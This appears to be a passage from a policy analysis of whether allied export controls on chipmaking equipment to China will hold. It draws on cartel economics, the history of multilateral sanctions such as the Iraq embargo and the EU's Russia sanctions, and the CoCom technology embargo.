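A cartel's members sell similar goods, so it works only if nearly all of them take part. Some stages of chipmaking are like this, but others have a single supplier whose refusal to sell is enough to cut off a buyer.

If n suppliers sell interchangeable machines and would have equal sales in open trade, m equals n when a single defector can meet the whole demand. With b = 1 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67 for two suppliers and 0.75 for three. A sole supplier has no rivals to take customers from, so m is 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

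An additional supplier country weakens denial if it makes a substitute for what the others sell, but strengthens it if it is the only source of another component the buyer needs. Suppose three countries make interchangeable machines and each has a 10% chance of giving way in a given year, independently of the others. The buyer then has a 27% chance of finding a willing seller that year. If the buyer instead needs three different components, each made in only one of the three countries, all three would have to give way, and the chance of that is 0.1%.

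EUV lithography, where ASML has no competitor, is the clearest case of a sole supplier, though Germany could in principle also stop production by withholding the Zeiss optics. The Dutch government doesn't have to worry that a rival will take the business if it restricts exports. But the Netherlands still bears most of the lost sales, while the security benefit is spread across all the allies, including those that sell China nothing.

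The Netherlands and Japan, which share control of DUV machines, differ in how tempted they are to sell them to China. Suppose total Chinese demand is worth 1.2 a year, and that in open trade one country would supply three-quarters of it and the other a quarter. If each gains a security benefit of b = 1 a year from denial and either could serve the whole market alone, the larger seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.92 to keep withholding, while the smaller needs only 0.63. In the cartel model of Ivaldi and colleagues, the smaller firm is more tempted to defect because it receives a smaller share of the cartel's profits. In a denial coalition, the smaller seller is less tempted because it gets the same security benefit while giving up fewer sales. It may be less tempted still if it lacks the factories to supply its rival's share quickly. On this reasoning, the Netherlands, home of the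 largest lithography company, is more likely than Japan to leave the coalition, unless the two value the security benefit very differently.

Etching machines, which carve the printed pattern into the wafer, are harder to withhold. The leading makers are Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so the two countries would both have to refuse to sell. Chinese companies such as AMEC and Naura also make etching machines, so even a united refusal may only slow Chinese chipmakers. This lowers b in the model. With two equal suppliers and s = 0.5, lowering b from 1 to 0.6 raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.91.

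A coalition is therefore likely to last longest where it controls a product with one supplier and no close substitute. Even there, its strength depends partly on the stages of the supply chain where it has less control. A chipmaker without EUV machines can make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines, at a higher cost. If the allies don't keep restricting DUV machines together, the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines achieves less, and the Dutch government has less reason to keep accepting the losses it causes.

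### How long cartels have lasted

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) provides the broadest evidence on real cartels. It compares statistical studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s and adds detailed case studies of 19 industries by historians and economists. Cartels in the statistical studies lasted about five years on average, with individual studies ranging from 3.7 to 10 years.

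Many cartels broke up in less than a year, others lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted for decades. Producers of aluminium phosphide fixed prices only from January to November 1990, because one major producer refused to cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown. Because lifetimes varied so much, the average is a poor guide to how long any one coalition will last.

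These figures also measure how long an agreement formally lasted, which can be longer than it was effective. A British government survey cited by Levenstein and Suslow found that firms in some industries carried out their agreements only in part, or not at all. Governments could likewise agree to chip controls and carry them out only in part, or not at all.

Legal cartels are probably a better guide to a coalition of governments than secret ones, because they can meet openly without risking prosecution. Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support, lasted longest in the comparison, at ten years on average. In Suslow's own study of 71 international cartels between the world wars, the average was 8.3 years. For the 28 cartels that the Second World War did not cut short, the average was 3.7 years, but this understates the normal lifespan because it leaves out the more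 durable cartels that were still running when the war began.

A hazard rate avoids this problem. It is the chance that a cartel that has lasted until now will end within the next year. Suslow's 71 cartels lasted about 590 years in total, and 28 of them ended through internal conflict or competition from outsiders, which gives a hazard rate of about 5% a year for those causes. If that rate were constant and nothing else could end a cartel, half would survive for about 14 years. In practice, the risk is highest in the early years, and war and other outside shocks accounted for another 42% of the endings in Suslow's sample.

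Levenstein and Suslow excluded cartels run by states, such as the oil exporters' group OPEC. Governments pursue stability and political influence as well as profit, and they can enforce an agreement in ways that companies cannot. A chip coalition is also run by governments, so these averages alone are not enough to estimate how long it will last. The reasons cartels failed may be a better guide than the number of years they lasted.

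### Outsiders and changing conditions

Secret cheating is central to Stigler's theory, but it ended only three of the case-study episodes that Levenstein and Suslow examined, or less than 10%. New competitors were the main cause of breakdown in just over a third. About a quarter ended because the members could not agree on terms, often after conditions had changed. The larger samples, which include two by the economist Paul Eckbo and one by James Griffin, show the causes less clearly.

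| Sample | Number of cartels or episodes | Cheating and disagreement | New competitors or substitutes | War and other outside shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% | None |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% | 42% |
| Case studies | About 50 | Under 10% cheating, about 25% disagreement | Just over 33% | About 15% |

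Griffin sometimes recorded more than one cause for the same cartel. Antitrust cases account for most of the remaining endings in the last two rows. The larger samples do not distinguish members that cheat in secret from those that openly demand a bigger share. The case studies do, but Levenstein and Suslow chose them for the quality of the research, so they are not a random sample. The evidence that cheating is a minor cause is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence that outsiders are a major cause, which appears in every row.

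The vitamin B6 cartel shows how fast outsiders can take market share from a cartel. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had concluded that their agreement was no longer viable. For a chip coalition, the most important potential entrant is China, the target of the controls, because it is both the main customer and the country with the most reason to build substitutes.

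Disagreement over terms is also a likely problem for chip controls. Each new generation of chips and machines forces the allies to decide again what to restrict, and each decision changes how much every country loses. Successful cartels built organisations to handle such changes, but the chip allies have no comparable body. American sugar refiners met every week in the 1920s to adapt their rules, and their trade association, the Sugar Institute, heard accusations of cheating much as a court would. When a refiner broke the rules, the others usually ignored the violation or matched the refiner's terms, and the agreement survived.

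Cartels also learned from failure. Swedish brewers spent about ten years on largely unsuccessful negotiations before they formed a working cartel in 1894, and a stronger version that began in 1906 lasted fifty years. In two statistical studies, more experienced cartels lasted longer. Early quarrels in a chip coalition are therefore only weak evidence that it is about to fail, provided its members use them to improve the rules.

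The repeated-game model still explains some breakdowns well. Before the First World War, the American company Dow Chemical agreed with German producers to stay out of certain bromide markets. Once the war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow for breaking the agreement, and Dow began selling in the markets reserved for them.

### Compensation and punishment

A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), tested which features help a cartel survive, using a sample of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven years.

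Antitrust authorities broke up 49 of the 81 cartels. Levenstein and Suslow counted the other 32 as natural deaths, including seven that ended because of outside competition, six that ended because of cheating, and 17 in which a member confessed in return for leniency. They counted confessions as natural deaths because the confessing member had decided the cartel was no longer worth keeping. The 81 cartels lasted a combined 654 years, so the rate of natural death was about 5% a year, close to the rate in Suslow's sample of cartels from between the wars.

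The study reports its results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a cartel with a certain feature is twice as likely to end in a given year as a similar cartel without it. For natural death, the ratio was 0.14 for cartels with a compensation scheme and 4.11 for cartels that had punished a member. If cartels with neither feature had a 5% risk of natural death each year, the risk would be about 0.7% for similar cartels with a compensation scheme and about 20% for those that had punished a member.

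In a compensation scheme, cartel members usually agreed in advance what to do when sales departed from the plan. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from those that had sold too little. This removed most of the gain from overselling without anyone having to prove it was deliberate. A third of the cartels had such a scheme.

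Only 19% had actually punished a member. When Løgstør, a maker of insulated pipes, rejected terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, prices in major markets fell by 20%. The cartel survived, but for some time its members met in twos and threes instead of all together.

Cartels that relied on a trade association had a hazard ratio for breakup of 0.22, which fits the sugar refiners' story. Having a member that couldn't cover its interest payments raised the ratio to 3.41, while general interest rates made no measurable difference. The weakest member's patience apparently mattered more than the average member's. The number of members had no clear effect, although theory predicts that larger groups are harder to hold together. This may be because large groups form a cartel only when they already have a way to manage it.

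The two main ratios are imprecise because they rest on only 32 natural deaths and about 15 cartels that punished. The reported statistics imply 95% ranges of roughly 0.03 to 0.6 for compensation and 1.2 to 14 for punishment. When Levenstein and Suslow accounted for market concentration, which they could do for only 57 cartels, the punishment ratio fell to 2.47 and was no longer statistically significant. The compensation ratio barely changed, at 0.15.

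### What convicted cartels can reveal

All 81 cartels had been caught, and they may differ from those that were not. Researchers disagree about which way this biases the evidence. Stigler thought the record contained too many failures, because successful conspiracies are less likely to be discovered. Levenstein and Suslow suspected very short-lived cartels were missing, since they can end before anyone notices.

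Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, showed that the average life of convicted cartels need not overstate or understate that of all cartels. If all cartels face the same yearly risks of collapse and discovery, the authorities catch the same fraction at every age, and the two averages match. If some cartels are more fragile than others, the authorities have fewer years to catch the fragile ones, which makes convicted cartels look too durable. But if a collapse prompts former members to confess, the authorities will catch more of the fragile ones. Harrington and Wei estimated that the overall distortion is modest, and that a cartel has about a 17% chance each year of collapsing or being discovered, which implies an average life of about six years.

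This result supports the averages, but there is still a problem with applying them to governments. Export controls are public and legal, so they face only the risk of collapse, and Harrington and Wei show that data on convicted cartels cannot separate that risk from the risk of discovery. The natural death rate of 5% a year is probably too low, because the sample excludes cartels that collapsed quietly and were never convicted. The 17% figure is too high as an estimate of collapse alone, because it includes discovery by the authorities.

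Levenstein and Suslow also could not date punishment and compensation year by year, so they recorded only whether each cartel had ever used them. A cartel that began punishing members in its final months therefore counts as having punished them throughout its life. If cartels tend to punish members when an agreement is already failing, punishment would be correlated with collapse even if it did not cause it.

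The same method may overstate how much compensation helps cartels last. A cartel that survives for fifteen years has more time to adopt a compensation scheme than one that fails after two, so long life may partly explain the schemes. Long-lived cartels also have more time to use punishment, which should make it look harmless, yet punishment is still associated with early collapse. Levenstein and Suslow interpret punishment mainly as a sign of deeper disagreement, and they suspect that compensation schemes reflect trust as well as creating good incentives. If they are right, a compensation scheme imposed on allies who distrust each other would achieve less than the ratio of 0.14 suggests.

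The study does not refute Green and Porter's argument that punishment holds a cartel together. Levenstein and Suslow measured punishments that members carried out, but they describe the threat of retaliation as critical to a cartel's success and almost universal in their sample. Because nearly every cartel had that threat, the data cannot show how long an agreement would last without it.

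## What the record of sanctions shows about coalitions wearing out

Countries that impose economic sanctions together resemble a chip coalition more closely than cartels do. In both, the members are governments that give up trade for political reasons, and some of their companies would gain if the coalition fell apart. The record of sanctions is also long, with more than 1,500 cases since 1950. The main difference is that most sanctions aim to coerce a government into changing its policy, whereas chip controls mainly aim to deny the target chips.

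### What wears out

Sanctions fatigue is the gradual weakening of sanctions that have not yet achieved their purpose. Governments may lose the political will to continue, allow more exceptions, or enforce the remaining rules less strictly. These can happen separately. For example, a government may vote to renew sanctions every year while its customs officers stop checking trucks.

Peez reports in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* that about 70% of EU citizens supported sanctions on Russia in spring 2026, and that this share had been stable since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Support exceeded 90% in Denmark and Sweden but was only about 30 to 45% in Cyprus, Greece, Bulgaria and Hungary. Any EU member can veto a renewal, so low support in a few countries may matter more than the average.

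Researchers can count waivers, licences and names removed from blacklists, but the value of the trade that these exceptions allow matters more than their number. In May 2026, after war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the United States temporarily waived its sanctions on purchases of Russian oil to contain the cost. The waiver frustrated European governments that were still applying pressure on Russia, and Peez argues that it weakened that pressure.

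Enforcement is the hardest of the three to measure. A fall in fines could mean that companies are obeying the rules or that officials have stopped looking, so economists study trade itself. *From imposition to lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) compares trade between sanctioning and sanctioned countries with the amount expected from each pair's usual trade and each country's overall trade that year. It estimates that complete trade sanctions eliminate about 58% of trade on average. The remaining trade could be smuggling or lawful exceptions, and total trade figures cannot separate the two.

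Countries that have agreed to the same rules can also enforce them differently. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, cite evidence that the 2014 sanctions on Russia had very different effects on trade across EU members. This is probably partly because the EU leaves enforcement to national authorities, which vary in capacity, but the members also sold Russia different goods.

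### Why a larger coalition may win less

Governments usually assume that sanctions work better when more countries join. Drezner (2000) tested this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, using 110 episodes from a dataset covering 1914 to 1990. In 61 of them nobody cooperated with the main sanctioning country, and in only ten was cooperation significant. Drezner scored cooperation from 1 to 4 and the target's concessions from 0 to 4, and recorded whether an international organisation had called for the sanctions or enforced them. He controlled for the costs to both sides, their previous relations and any outside help the target received.

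Without an international organisation's support, more cooperation went with smaller concessions (a coefficient of −0.594). The interaction between cooperation and institutional support was 0.915, so with an organisation's support the coefficient on cooperation becomes 0.915 − 0.594, or 0.321. These coefficients show the direction of the effect, but they are not points on the concession scale. The −0.594 and the 0.915 were both statistically significant, which is evidence that organisations make cooperation more useful, but this does not establish that the combined effect of 0.321 is above zero.

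Drezner attributes the result to backsliding. A coalition may form quickly because each government expects the others to join, even if none of them is strongly committed. If one government then leaves, the others have less reason to stay. A target that expects this can wait for the coalition to collapse instead of making concessions.

The American grain embargo of 1980 followed this pattern. President Carter restricted sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, and eight days later the other main exporters promised not to exploit the embargo. Within days, the Soviet government offered Argentina 25% more than the market price. Argentina withdrew and in April signed a five-year sales agreement. Australia and then Canada also increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after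 taking office in 1981.

According to Drezner, international organisations prevent such collapses mainly by reassuring the members. They can also channel payments to wavering governments, and they allow leaders to argue to domestic lobbies that breaking the agreement would damage the organisation too. He doubts that coalitions can rely on punishing defectors, because the remaining members often have little to gain from carrying out the threat after a defection. This is consistent with Levenstein and Suslow's finding that cartels with compensation schemes lasted longer than cartels that had punished a member.

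Drezner did not observe members leaving, which weakens this explanation. His measure of cooperation covers what governments committed to at the start, and he inferred the backsliding from the small concessions that followed. In a separate model of how long sanctions lasted, neither cooperation (0.007) nor institutional support (0.479) had a statistically significant effect. This does not refute him, because an episode continues as long as the main sanctioning country keeps its sanctions, even if every ally has left. Organisations might also shorten some episodes by winning concessions sooner. But the result does not directly support the claim that coalitions without an organisation fall apart faster.

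Another possibility is that governments build large coalitions mainly for disputes they are unlikely to win. Drezner looked for signs of this and found no significant link between cooperation and either territorial disputes or previous hostility. He could not measure how determined each side was, so he could not rule this out.

### What newer data changed

*Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) repeated the comparison with a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). Multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones, the opposite of the pattern in the older data. The advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution was involved. One theory behind this test predicts that a coalition with a single demand does better than a lone country, but that a coalition with several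 demands needs an institution to keep its members from disagreeing about which to pursue.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) later used TIES to check how far such findings depend on the choice of statistical model. The dataset contains 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, including threats that governments never had to carry out. The study ran 262,143 regressions, one for every possible combination of 18 factors that earlier research had linked to success. Only two factors reliably predicted success for both threats and imposed sanctions: the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target. Having more than one sanctioning country was also among the 18 factors, but it did not reliably predict success for both.

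The two lines of research agree that having an institution helps a coalition, but they disagree about how coalitions without one perform. Drezner's conclusion that such a coalition does worse than a country acting alone now looks doubtful, since it rests on fewer cases and leaves out successful threats. His claim that institutions help has held up better, and it is relevant to the chip allies, who coordinate their controls without an organisation of their own.

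### How long sanctions last

The sanctions episodes Drezner studied lasted about five years on average, close to the average for cartels, though the most common length was less than a year. The average is similar in the Global Sanctions Data Base, which now covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, but it varies widely between decades.

| Sanctions included | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Begun between 1914 and 1990, followed to 1995 | About 5 years on average; 70% lasted less than 5 | Drezner |
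| In force between 1950 and 2020 | About 5.5 years on average | Kwon and colleagues |
| Begun in the 1950s and since ended | More than 13 years on average | Felbermayr and colleagues |
| Begun in the 1960s and since ended | 9 years on average | Felbermayr and colleagues |
| Begun in the 2010s and since ended | 2.7 years on average | Felbermayr and colleagues |

The apparent decline since the 1950s in how long sanctions last is partly an illusion, because the averages count only sanctions that have ended. Sanctions imposed in 2015 could be counted in 2023 only if they had lasted eight years or less. If every sanction had a constant 5% chance of ending each year, sanctions would last 20 years on average, but those that ended within their first nine years would have lasted only about four.

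Averages also combine sanctions that wore out with sanctions that worked, so an average duration of five years does not mean that coalitions usually give up after five years. Of the 455 cases in which governments said they were defending human rights, about 40% were still in force, another 40% had ended in total or partial success, 5% in a negotiated settlement and 15% in failure. Only the failures are clearly relevant to fatigue, although officials may have described some retreats as successes.

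How long sanctions last also depends on their type. Financial and travel sanctions are less likely to be lifted, which Felbermayr and colleagues attribute to their low cost for the countries imposing them. They also cite a study that distinguished sanctions that ended because the target complied from those that ended because the sanctioning country gave up. Giving up was more likely for trade sanctions and travel bans. Chip controls restrict trade and can be expensive for the seller, so the durability of cheap financial sanctions is a poor guide to how long chip controls will last.

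The design of sanctions may also affect how long they last. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) uses official documents to track how the EU, the United Nations, the United States and regional organisations ended their sanctions. Its dataset has 399 cases and treats each sender separately, so it can show one coalition member lifting its sanctions while another keeps them. Sanctions lasted longer when the sender had invested in monitoring or changed its goals, and ended sooner when it had stated clear conditions for lifting them.

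These are correlations, and longer-lasting sanctions are not always better. Governments may invest in monitoring because they already expect a long dispute. Clear conditions can shorten sanctions by showing the target how to end them, or by giving a tired coalition a respectable way out. Adding new goals may prolong sanctions even though it makes the target less likely to meet all the demands.

### How the Iraq embargo eroded

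Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 661, which banned nearly all trade with Iraq. To win support, the United States presented the invasion as an attack on national sovereignty and forgave large debts. Jordan, Turkey and other neighbouring states received payments for the trade they lost. Many economists expected the embargo to force Iraq out of Kuwait within a year, but an American-led military coalition drove it out first, in February 1991.

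The Council then changed the goal. Resolution 687 kept the embargo in place until Iraq gave up its weapons of mass destruction. It set no expiry date, so ending the embargo required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto even after other governments had lost faith in the policy.

Political support for the sanctions weakened as ordinary Iraqis suffered. Reports of a huge rise in child deaths did much to turn opinion against the embargo, though Dyson and Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the rise had not happened. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China were pressing the Council to relax the sanctions.

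The exceptions grew in steps. In 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq sell about $2 billion of oil every six months to pay for food, medicine and other civilian needs. Iraq accepted in 1996, and exports resumed that December. The Council raised the limit to about $5.3 billion in 1998 and removed it in December 1999. These changes relieved hardship, but they also gave Iraq control over contracts that foreign companies wanted.

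Enforcement had gaps from the beginning. The Council tolerated Jordan's purchases of Iraqi oil because Jordan depended on them, and trucks carried more across the Turkish border. In late 2000 Syria began importing Iraqi oil through a pipeline. A UN-appointed inquiry led by Paul Volcker later found that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks on the contracts it was allowed to sign. The Council ended the trade embargo only in May 2003, after the American-led invasion.

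### How the EU has kept renewing its sanctions on Russia

The EU's sanctions on Russia, by contrast, expire unless every member agrees to renew them, so a single government can end them by refusing. They began in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Until September 2026 the blacklist of people and organisations came up for renewal every six months, so members renewed it unanimously about two dozen times.

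That record is impressive, but the next vote could still fail. If the votes were independent, two dozen successes in a row would be consistent with a risk of failure from almost zero to about 12% per vote. At 12%, the blacklist would have less than a 50% chance of surviving another six votes.

EU members have used the threat of a veto to bargain over sanctions. In June 2026, EU leaders agreed to extend sanctions on Russia for 12 months, as part of their first unanimous conclusions on Ukraine since March 2025, according to Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ sa dohodli na predĺžení sankcií voči Rusku o 12 mesiacov* (2026). But veto threats left a new package negotiated in July "significantly watered down", according to Euronews' *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (2026).

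The blacklist came close to lapsing in September. Slovakia insisted on renewing it for the usual six months rather than the proposed 12, according to the Robert Lansing Institute's *One Against 26* (2026). France and Slovakia both blocked agreement, so ambassadors could extend the list by only a week, Euronews reported in *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026).

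EU members settled on 22 September by removing two billionaires, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, and renewing the rest of the list for three years. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) reports that France and Luxembourg requested the removals. Kenyon says instead that Slovakia demanded both and that France offered Usmanov's as a compromise, in a newsletter article written during the dispute, *Slovakia Blocks EU Russia Sanctions Rollover* (2026). The three Baltic states put both men on their own national lists, according to Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026).

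The exception covered few names, since about 3,000 people and organisations stayed on the list. In return, the coalition replaced six votes over three years with one. Even at a 12% risk of failure per vote, that would raise the chance of getting through the three years from 46% to 88%. But other governments have now seen what a veto can obtain, and the next vote, in September 2029, will give more leverage to a government that wants something. Neither the blacklist nor the EU's economic sanctions, which the EU now renews every 12 months, was due for a vote in December 2026.

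### Why sanctions can outlast their effect

The Iraq embargo and the EU's sanctions both stayed in force for more than twelve years under opposite voting rules. The rule for Iraq protected the embargo from repeal, but the embargo eroded through exceptions and smuggling. The EU's rule exposes disagreement at every renewal, so governments have repeatedly had to confirm their support or say what they wanted in return. An export control with no expiry date is more like the Iraq embargo in this respect, because it stays legally in force unless someone acts to remove it.

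Sanctions may also survive because they have stopped costing much. Kwon and colleagues found that trade recovered to its earlier level, and even exceeded it, after sanctions lasting six years or less, but showed little sign of recovering after longer ones. By then buyers had probably found other suppliers, so the companies that had lost them had less to gain from lobbying to end the sanctions.

The model from the cartel section shows how this can hold a coalition together. With no extra customers to gain, a member keeps withholding as long as its discount factor is at least s/b, where s is its forgone sales and b is its security benefit. If s starts at 0.5 and b at 1, and both fall by 20% a year, the threshold stays at 0.5. After ten years, the security benefit is only about 11% of its starting value. The coalition has survived because its members no longer have much reason to leave, but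 it now achieves little.

A sanctions coalition can hold while its target finds other buyers, as Russia did for its oil. European countries had been the largest buyers, but by early 2023 they were buying almost none. China and India's combined share of Russia's crude exports rose from 26% in 2021 to nearly 75%, according to research cited by Felbermayr and colleagues. The sanctions still had some effect, because Russia had to sell on worse terms, but the effect was smaller than European compliance alone would suggest.

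How long a chip control has been in force is weak evidence that it still works. Better evidence would be the price the target pays for restricted goods, the quantity of those goods it obtains through other countries, and the quality of its substitutes.

### From coercion to denial

Sanctions have a poor record of coercing governments and a better one of limiting what they can do, but Peez notes that the limits are harder to see. People can see that Russia is still at war, but not which operations sanctions kept its army from carrying out. Voters and allied governments may underestimate chip controls for the same reason. A new Chinese chip makes the news, but nobody can observe the chips that Chinese companies would have made with unrestricted access to chipmaking machines.

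Drezner's warning about coalitions without an organisation applies less strongly when the aim is to deny a country technology than when it is to win concessions. Without institutional support, sanctions cost the target an average of 1.0% of its national income when nobody cooperated with the main sanctioning country and 3.3% when cooperation was significant. Coalitions could therefore do more economic damage even where they won smaller concessions. Economic damage is only a rough measure of denial, since a country can lose a great deal of income and still obtain the one technology it wants most. But a country that tries to wait out a denial coalition goes without the technology in the meantime, whatever it decides about concessions.

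Backsliding remains a danger where suppliers sell similar goods. The grain embargo failed because Soviet buyers could replace American wheat with Argentine wheat. Japan and the Netherlands both make DUV machines, so either could undermine the controls by selling what the other withholds.

Denial also lacks a natural end. A government under coercive sanctions can comply and have them lifted, but China could not end a policy of denial by changing its behaviour unless the allies made that an explicit condition. Attia and Grauvogel's results suggest that sanctions without such conditions tend to last longer. Without them, the target also has no reason to stop looking for substitutes. A good enough substitute defeats a policy of denial outright, whereas adapting to coercive sanctions helps the target resist them.

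The Iraq embargo was widely evaded by the late 1990s, but it helped keep Iraq from rebuilding its most dangerous weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of these weapons and concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had decayed since 1991. UN inspectors also contributed by destroying much of the equipment before they left in 1998, as did repeated bombing. The case suggests that a coalition can lose control of trade in oil and consumer goods while still denying the target a short list of items that its members watch closely. CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, is a closer precedent for chips because its purpose from the start was to deny technology.

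## CoCom: a technology embargo that lasted 45 years and leaked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) grew out of informal talks in Paris in October 1949, according to a CIA chronology, and closed in March 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to withhold militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. The coalition lasted about 45 years, roughly nine times the average for cartels or sanctions. But it kept technology from the Soviet Union for much less time, because the Soviets acquired many of the listed goods, often within a few years of wanting them.

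### A gentlemen's agreement

CoCom had no treaty and possibly no founding document. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment [OTA], 1979), described it as a "gentlemen's agreement" whose members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. Some governments had doubted at the outset that the embargo was legal, and others did not want to defend it in public. West German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it.

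At first, American aid held the members together. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in American aid, more than three times its trade with Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods, though no president ever did so. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade with Eastern Europe had grown to $2.5 billion. The United States had lost most of its financial leverage, yet CoCom lasted almost four more decades. OTA concluded that governments tolerated it because they saw military risks in ending it.

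The members kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered "dual-use" goods such as computers and machine tools that have both civilian and military uses. It divided these goods into those members would not sell, those they would sell in limited quantities, and those they would sell freely but report.

Every decision had to be unanimous, so any member could block an addition, a removal or an exception. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), by a panel of American experts, defended this rule for additions but not for removals. One member could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the restriction, and those others might then enforce it carelessly.

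A company that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country applied to its own government, which could ask the other members for an exception. Delegates met weekly to consider these requests. In an early discussion recorded in CIA files, an American delegate conceded that each country had a sovereign right to make the final decision. Governments openly overrode CoCom only about 12 times in its first 30 years. According to OTA, they more often kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

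### How the embargo wore down

The controls on China weakened first. During the Korean War the members had adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. After the war, several allies wanted to trade with China. The United States blocked every attempt to revise the rules, so the allies asked for exceptions. Kalijarvi's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (1957) put these requests at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956.

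Under pressure from Britain and Japan, the United States agreed in April 1957 to ease the controls, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*. That was not enough for Britain, whose foreign secretary told Parliament in May that the differential "should not continue" (Hansard, 1957). Britain dropped it within days, and other allies followed. Until then the written rules had barely changed, but requests for exceptions had grown 26-fold in two years, so the requests gave a much better warning that allies would abandon the differential.

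The embargo on the Soviet bloc survived, with a shorter list. OTA cites an estimate that the industrial list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. These counts suggest that CoCom's list grew in crises and shrank between them, whereas *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Texas National Security Review*) argues that export controls tend to expand over time. The counts are a rough measure because a single entry can cover a whole class of computers.

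The members approved exceptions more freely in the 1970s, when East and West tried to reduce tensions under a policy known as détente. OTA's figures cover four of those years.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | $214 million |

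Members withdrew the remaining requests or were still considering them at the end of the year. Approvals in these years ranged from about 840 to 1,650, up from an average of about 510 a year from 1971 to 1973. Lind and Mastanduno give a higher figure, writing that exceptions ran into the thousands annually. The value approved was 19 times higher in 1977 than in 1967, though value is a poor guide to military importance. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

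The United States made about 42% of the requests in these four years, more than any other member. It also objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. Its allies considered this hypocritical, and many suspected that American officials were protecting American exporters. The National Academies panel later looked for evidence of this and found none, but the suspicion made cooperation harder.

CoCom's members reversed a decade of backsliding only after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, which ended détente. They agreed to stop granting exceptions for Soviet buyers, and in January 1982 they held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years. Over the next three years they added robotics, some machine tools and chipmaking equipment to the control list, and settled a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. By 1987 the National Academies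 panel considered CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

### The pipeline and the milling machines

CoCom's members had their worst quarrel during its revival. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States restricted sales of equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. It then extended these sanctions to foreign companies that used American technology. According to Lind and Mastanduno, European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. The United States lifted them in November 1982.

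An earlier attempt had gone little better. In 1962 the United States asked its allies to stop selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. OTA found that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe.

The 1982 dispute did lasting damage, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991). Britain and France used laws that forbade companies on their territory to obey the American ban, and the other members distrusted American motives for years. Foreign companies also largely ignored American rules on reselling American goods. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987) reports that independent foreign firms submitted only 10% of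 the applications for permission to resell them.

Yet the members tightened their joint controls on the Soviet Union during and after the dispute. The National Academies panel explained that they disagreed about methods and about using trade to punish Soviet behaviour, but agreed on keeping military technology from the Soviet Union. That was the embargo's central purpose so, as with cartels, a bitter quarrel was only weak evidence that the embargo would collapse.

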